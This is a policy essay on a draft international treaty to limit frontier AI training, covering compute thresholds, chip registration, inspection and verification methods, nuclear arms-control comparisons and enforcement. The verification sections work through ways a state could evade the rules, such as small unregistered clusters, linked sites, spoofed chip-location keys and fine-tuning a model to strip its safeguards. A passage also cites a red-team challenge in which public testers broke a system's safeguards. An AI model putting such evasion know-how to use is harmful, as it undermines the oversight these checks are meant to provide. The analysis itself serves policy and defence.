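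Small groups have not produced strong commitments either. The G7 leaders' texts in June 2026 dealt with AI mainly as a danger to children. The San Francisco Declaration, signed by ten governments, does not oblige them to refuse any sales. Even the United States and China, which need to persuade only each other, have not agreed to any limit on development. Small groups can agree on demanding commitments more easily, but only if their members want them.

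An agreement with many members can also be strong. In 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to it, and its limits have become stricter as its membership has grown. Poorer countries had an incentive to join because members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

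Some of that could carry over to AI. The countries that control advanced chips could offer easier access to those that protect their data centres and report incidents, and could pay for the staff this requires. That would give governments that put capacity-building first a reason to accept security rules. The comparison is weaker for a limit on frontier models, because companies could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals with others that did the same job, but a country that gives up a more capable AI model has no equally powerful safe substitute.

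## A draft treaty and the problem of checking compliance

None of these forums has limited frontier models, but four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, have drafted a treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, each with a commentary. The researchers think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft, published in November 2025, has no official standing, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. But it contains numbers and deadlines, so readers can work out where a government could cheat.

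### What the draft would forbid

Any country could join, but every decision of the treaty's Executive Council would need the votes of both the United States and China, its first members. A technical body under the Council would keep registers, review training runs and adjust the rules. Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing it, as it does with nuclear inspections.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits compute:

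| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft calls the lower limit the "Monitored Threshold" and the upper one the "Strict Threshold". The Strict Threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, so it could not legally repeat that run under the treaty. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were already above the limit in mid-2025. The technical body could allow larger runs for safe purposes, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

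The treaty would also cover chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

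The limits on research go further than anything in the senators' letters. Governments would have to ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training over many sites, or improves AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. In the United States, a ban on publication would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

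If a government suspected a secret project abroad, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval, up to 20 times a year. A government accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain. The Council could then order more monitoring, demand that the government give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

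Because the Council needs the votes of both China and the United States, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, though a government might use one to protect an ordinary military secret.

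The draft does not specify what would bring it into force, although several of its deadlines run from the date it takes effect. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it. An AI treaty would need a similar clause naming at least the United States and China. Without one, the first countries to ratify might have to stop frontier training while the two leading AI countries continued.

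### What 16 chips can do

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is just small enough to stay off the register. Each chip can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 50% of that speed. Scher and colleagues consider this realistic but optimistic. The cluster then performs

16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

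Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time the cluster needs:

- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP takes 73 days.
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes two years.

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the last figure rises to five years. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the reporting limit within days, but would need years to train a forbidden model from scratch.

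The limit on further training is easier to break. The owner could give a published model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training in under 11 weeks, perhaps to remove its safeguards or make it better at hacking. This would be difficult with the largest published models, because their weights alone take up about 1,000 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but many smaller models would fit.

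Someone could also link ten such clusters over the internet. If the distance between them didn't slow them down, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 73 days, using about $5 million worth of chips. The draft treats clusters that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the ten small sites were linked.

### Why better algorithms weaken the limit

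Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, the unregistered cluster becomes more dangerous even if its owner never buys another chip:

| Years after the limit takes effect | Compute needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 years |
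| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 9 days |

A few months later, the run would fall below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and nobody would have to report it. Progress may be much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, the run would fall below the threshold in about 14 months. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

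The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would bring more ordinary users under inspection. Limits on compute would no longer work if a gaming computer could eventually train a dangerous model, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. Research is harder to check, however, because a few people can work on a new algorithm without a large data centre.

A limit on training does not cover all progress, because many models give better answers when they can compute for longer before replying. The draft assumes that running existing models is safe, based on what they could do in August 2025. That assumption has become less certain. Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role AI coding agents now have in AI engineering as a possible early sign of AI speeding up its own development.

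### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start by comparing suppliers' sales records with each country's chip register. A gap would show that chips were missing but not where they were. A government could hide chips by buying them from smugglers or reporting working ones as broken.

The count would also have to be very accurate. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Suppose the true number is 100,000 and inspectors find 99% of them. The 1,000 they miss could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than 12 days if someone connected them in one place.

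Location checks could show where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Someone trying to cheat could steal the key and put it in another device near the trusted computer, or refuse to install the tracking software.

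Large data centres are much harder to hide than small clusters of chips because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and often the waste heat. A government could hide its chips inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Sixteen chips need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites cannot find them.

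Inspectors inside a building can count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register, but a host with enough warning could move some chips out first. The draft lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles during the 24 hours before entry, which would make a large removal difficult.

### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre could still run a forbidden training job. Chips usually exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so inspectors could fit network cables that are fast enough for ordinary use but too slow for training. This would become less reliable as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips, which both large companies and small groups are working on.

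Another method is to repeat some of the work. The operator records which programs ran, with what data and what results, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 0.95.

This works only if the records cover every chip's work. An operator could leave some chips out, so inspectors would also need cameras and power measurements.

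A chip could eventually do much of the checking itself. It could record its workloads, block forbidden ones, or switch off unless it regularly received permission. But a government with skilled engineers might open the chip and disable these features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a state trying to cheat secretly. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in a year or two if they knew where the chips were.

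Whistleblowers could reveal things cameras would miss, such as a research group in a military building. The draft would void contracts that stop them from speaking, and offer asylum to them and their families. A government could respond by using a small, loyal team and threatening relatives who stayed behind. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. By the draft's rough estimate, the leading AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, so people would notice if a few dozen well-known ones disappeared.

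Scher and colleagues rated how useful several of these methods would be to foreign inspectors. The ratings are their own judgements and do not come from trials:

| Method | Smallest cluster for which they rate it very useful | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 16 H100s | Companies have records, but there is no international register |
| Location checks by software | None | Chips in use when the draft appeared lacked them; a bill in Congress would require tracking |
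| Satellites and power data | 10,000 | Available now |
| Visits by inspectors | 100 | Routine at nuclear sites, but no agreement provides them for AI |
| Monitoring of chip use | Not rated | Prototypes and demonstrations, according to Barnett |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Some national protection, but no international channel |

With these methods, governments could find a huge secret data centre today, but they could not yet be confident of finding small clusters or of knowing what chips were computing. The draft's timetable would therefore require large clusters to be registered on the first day and those near the 16-chip limit only in the second year, although the treaty text requires all of them to be registered within 120 days.

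If inspectors could not tell whether a data centre was obeying the rules, the draft treaty would require it to be switched off until they could. This is the most reliable check available now, but probably the least popular, because the owner could not use the chips during the shutdown.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The Van Hollen letter cited American and Soviet nuclear agreements as a precedent for verification, and some of those agreements allowed very intrusive checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories and could weigh departing lorries and sometimes X-ray them. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and each side shared nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

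The International Atomic Energy Agency has also shown that inspectors can monitor civilian industry. It uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world, and data centres could have similar equipment. Nuclear technology and AI also both depend on a few suppliers of essential parts, so governments can monitor new production more easily than they can search for existing stock.

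The comparison with arms control is weaker in other respects. Governments own the missiles that arms control treaties limit, while private companies build most frontier AI. Those companies have trade secrets to protect, and American ones might demand compensation if the US government took control of their chips.

A more serious difference is that software is easy to copy. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead is gone by watching workers take it apart, but nobody can prove that a company that deleted a dangerous model kept no copy. The weights of a leading published model fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. This is a good reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, since even a government that deleted every copy could not convince its rivals that it had.

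AI chips also have far more civilian uses than warheads do. Nuclear fuel has a valuable civilian use too, and the NPT allows power stations under inspection. But a uranium plant needs special equipment to make weapons material, whereas chips running a commercial AI service could be used to train a forbidden model later the same day.

A nuclear limit also goes out of date more slowly than a limit on training compute. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was then, but a model trained today with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is more capable than one trained with the same compute a few years ago. Even the simpler nuclear limit took 16 years to enter into force, largely because the United States wanted better ways to measure the explosions.

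India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. Most people consider the NPT a success despite these failures, because it kept the number of nuclear powers low. Scher and colleagues want a stricter standard for superintelligence, one that no arms control treaty has met, because they think a single failure could kill everyone.

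### Who would negotiate for the United States

The United States had fewer arms control specialists in 2026 than before. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was merging the State Department's arms control and non-proliferation bureaus and cutting staff in that part of the department by roughly 22%. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired on 5 February with no successor.

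At a Senate hearing on 24 March, Democrats warned that the administration was dismantling what it would need to negotiate new agreements. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control treaties, expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity. But the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, saw it as a chance to make the department's arms control work more effective.

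A smaller office could still negotiate a short political commitment. The draft AI treaty would need a larger staff, including lawyers, chip engineers, and people who know how inspections work in practice. The experts who helped monitor missiles could design some of the rules for data centres, but they may leave the government if it has no inspections for them to run. Treasury officials have led much of the recent work with China on AI, and they have little reason to employ inspectors.

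The department could test whether Carnegie is right by working with CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to plan a trial inspection of one American data centre. If the department could not find enough qualified staff for that inspection, it would not be ready to negotiate a treaty covering thousands of data centres.

### Intrusion, power and lost benefits

Inspections could help a rival steal the technology they are meant to control. Under the draft, developers would show the technical body all the code and data for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Inspectors could not take data away, and governments would not get access to one another's models without the owner's permission. But the technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. An American company might reasonably fear that its training methods would reach the Chinese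 government.

Scher and colleagues admit that information could leak and that the United States would lose its lead, but they argue that the danger of a race outweighs both. Their draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This protects secrets but would also make those sites the most attractive places to cheat. Letting inspectors use a sealed computer that reports only whether a run broke the rules could reduce the problem, though both governments would have to trust the computer.

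The treaty would also give two governments a great deal of power. The Council could change the treaty without the consent of other members, who could only make suggestions. A government could use the rules on researchers and chips to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a much greater concentration of power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. But if it is decades away, people would live under the treaty's surveillance long before anyone could build superintelligence.

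Even so, the draft could restrict this power better without losing its purpose. It could give other members a vote on amendments and let courts review how national agencies treat researchers. Giving more members a vote would slow decisions, but the technical body could still use its emergency power to change a limit for 30 days.

The treaty would also deprive people of whatever better AI would have provided, including new medicines and higher incomes. To reduce this loss, the draft allows existing models and specialised research. But a general model might make discoveries that a specialised one would miss, and nobody can say how often that would happen.

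The choice depends heavily on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 could reasonably prefer the benefits. Even at 10%, the case for the treaty also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, because a secret project could still succeed.

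### How the limits could end

The draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the limits once researchers had years of success in solving safety problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. These conditions are not binding, so a government that joined would not know what it had to achieve for the limits to be lifted.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier agreements, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set conditions that would end the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how one country can leave. For AI, several conditions are possible, and each has a weakness:

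| Condition for relaxing the limits | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone can see when it has arrived | Companies can prepare to race again, even if the danger remains |
| No serious AI incidents | Governments can count incidents | Someone could cause one on purpose, and safety under the limits says little about safety without them |
| Experts agree that the danger has fallen | It concerns the danger itself | Governments and experts may weigh the dangers differently |
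| A joint international AI project | It would reduce competition | A country whose membership was essential could hold it up |

Passing even a precise safety test can give false confidence. Finke describes a system whose makers paid people to trick it into producing harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, none of the testers succeeded in all ten test cases. When the makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

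Finke therefore recommends a treaty that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This would make it easier for a doubtful government to join, but a government that wanted to race could simply reject every proposal until the treaty expired.

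The two papers also differ on how a country could leave early. Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. This would let a member respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. The draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over.

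A country that wanted to leave to race would probably not hand over its chips. But four months might be too short for the others to respond, especially if the departing country already had data centres ready. A compromise would allow withdrawal after four months but require monitors to stay for a year. The others would then at least know what the departing country was doing, as long as it let the monitors stay.

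### Enforcement by force

The draft lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council as steps before any use of force. A country that took military action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not seize territory or overthrow a government, and the Council would review the action afterwards. In an emergency, however, any member could attack first without the Council's permission.

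The legal basis for a strike is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter describes that right as applying "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members could agree among themselves not to treat a strike as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have accepted that rule.

The threat of force is also least convincing against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a strike might then be too late.

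Scher and colleagues argue that a clear military threat deters cheating and makes an actual attack less likely. This may be true for a country with few data centres and no nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side also resumed training. That deters cheating only if the other side discovers the violation in time to catch up. Better detection would therefore strengthen the treaty more than adding military threats would.

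### Why waiting could make a treaty harder

Governments that doubt the danger may want to decide later. Barnett, who is one of the draft's four authors, warns that they could lose the ability to do so. Several developments would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse:

- Chips could spread to so many places that nobody could find enough of them.
- Better algorithms and distributed training could make small clusters sufficient.
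- A company could train or release a dangerous model whose copies nobody could recall.
- People and businesses could come to depend so much on AI progress that voters would reject limits.

The third development would change the inspectors' task, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a published model were dangerous, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters, and the draft's 16-chip limit would leave too many of them unmonitored.

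No one, including Barnett, can currently say when any of these changes would become irreversible. This uncertainty is a reason for governments to prepare early, but it does not show that they should halt development now. They could record where large chip clusters are, require location checks in new chips and pay for research on monitoring. They could also encourage small companies to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep more chips in data centres that inspectors could find.

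These steps would require much less sacrifice than a pause and would help against smuggling, for instance, even if no treaty followed. But a system that can find every large cluster also gives governments more power over the people who use those clusters. China might also see American tracking as another way to control its access to chips. A joint trial of data-centre monitoring would give both sides something in return.

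The draft includes a gradual route to negotiating limits. In the first stage, the two governments would make a joint declaration and share limited information. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi promised in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. Notice of large training runs would be a natural next request, because it would show whether the governments were willing to reveal their plans before they tried to agree on a limit.
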